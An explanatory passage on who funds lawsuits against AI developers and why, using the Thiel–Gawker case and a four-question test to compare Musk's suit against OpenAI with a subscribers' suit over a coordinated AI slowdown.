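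Some people fund lawsuits for reasons other than profit. The investor Peter Thiel secretly spent about $10 million on cases against Gawker Media, including a privacy suit by the wrestler Hulk Hogan. Hogan's lawyers dropped a claim that Gawker's insurance might have covered, which made more sense for a funder who wanted the company itself to pay than for a client who wanted to be paid. The jury awarded $140 million in 2016 and Gawker went bankrupt. An AI developer could similarly pay for families to sue a competitor, and no general federal rule would require it to disclose this, though the federal court handling the slowdown case requires plaintiffs in proposed class actions to name anyone funding them.

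Charitable donors can pay for a case that will never make money and insist on publishing the documents. But a donor who wants a precedent may prefer to continue the case when the family that sued would rather settle.

### A test for any suit

A plaintiff's identity reveals less than the details of the case, so it is better to ask four questions:

- Would the court order or payment that the plaintiff wants make AI development safer?
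- Who would collect the money, or gain a business advantage?
- Could the plaintiff drop the case in return for a private benefit?
- Would the important facts become public?

Musk's suit over OpenAI's mission and the subscribers' suit over the slowdown give nearly opposite answers.

| | Musk v. OpenAI | Subscribers v. four developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safer if the plaintiff wins? | Perhaps slightly, through OpenAI's leadership and the charity's funds | Probably not, because developers couldn't agree to slow down |
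| Who gains? | OpenAI's charitable arm; also xAI, as a competitor | Subscribers, a little each; their lawyers, a lot |
| Can the plaintiff drop it for private gain? | Yes | Yes, until the judge certifies a class; then the judge must approve |
| Do facts become public? | Thousands of pages did | Mostly known already, apart from what the companies discussed privately |

Musk does better on these questions than might be expected of a rival. By the time of the trial he was asking for the money to go to the charity, and the case put sworn testimony about OpenAI's leaders on the record. He does worst on the third question. He had already dropped one version of the suit in 2024, and he could have settled the second for something that helped xAI and left the charity with nothing. If an attorney general had joined the case, Musk could still have settled his own claims, but the state could have continued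 without him.

The subscribers aren't competitors and may sincerely want safer AI, yet a win for them would probably do more harm. That depends on what the developers were discussing. If discovery showed that they had used safety talks to agree on prices or to delay expensive protections, as the carmakers allegedly did, an injunction would be good for safety too. A judge could also write a narrow order that forbids secret agreements about release dates and expressly allows the companies to share test results and warnings.
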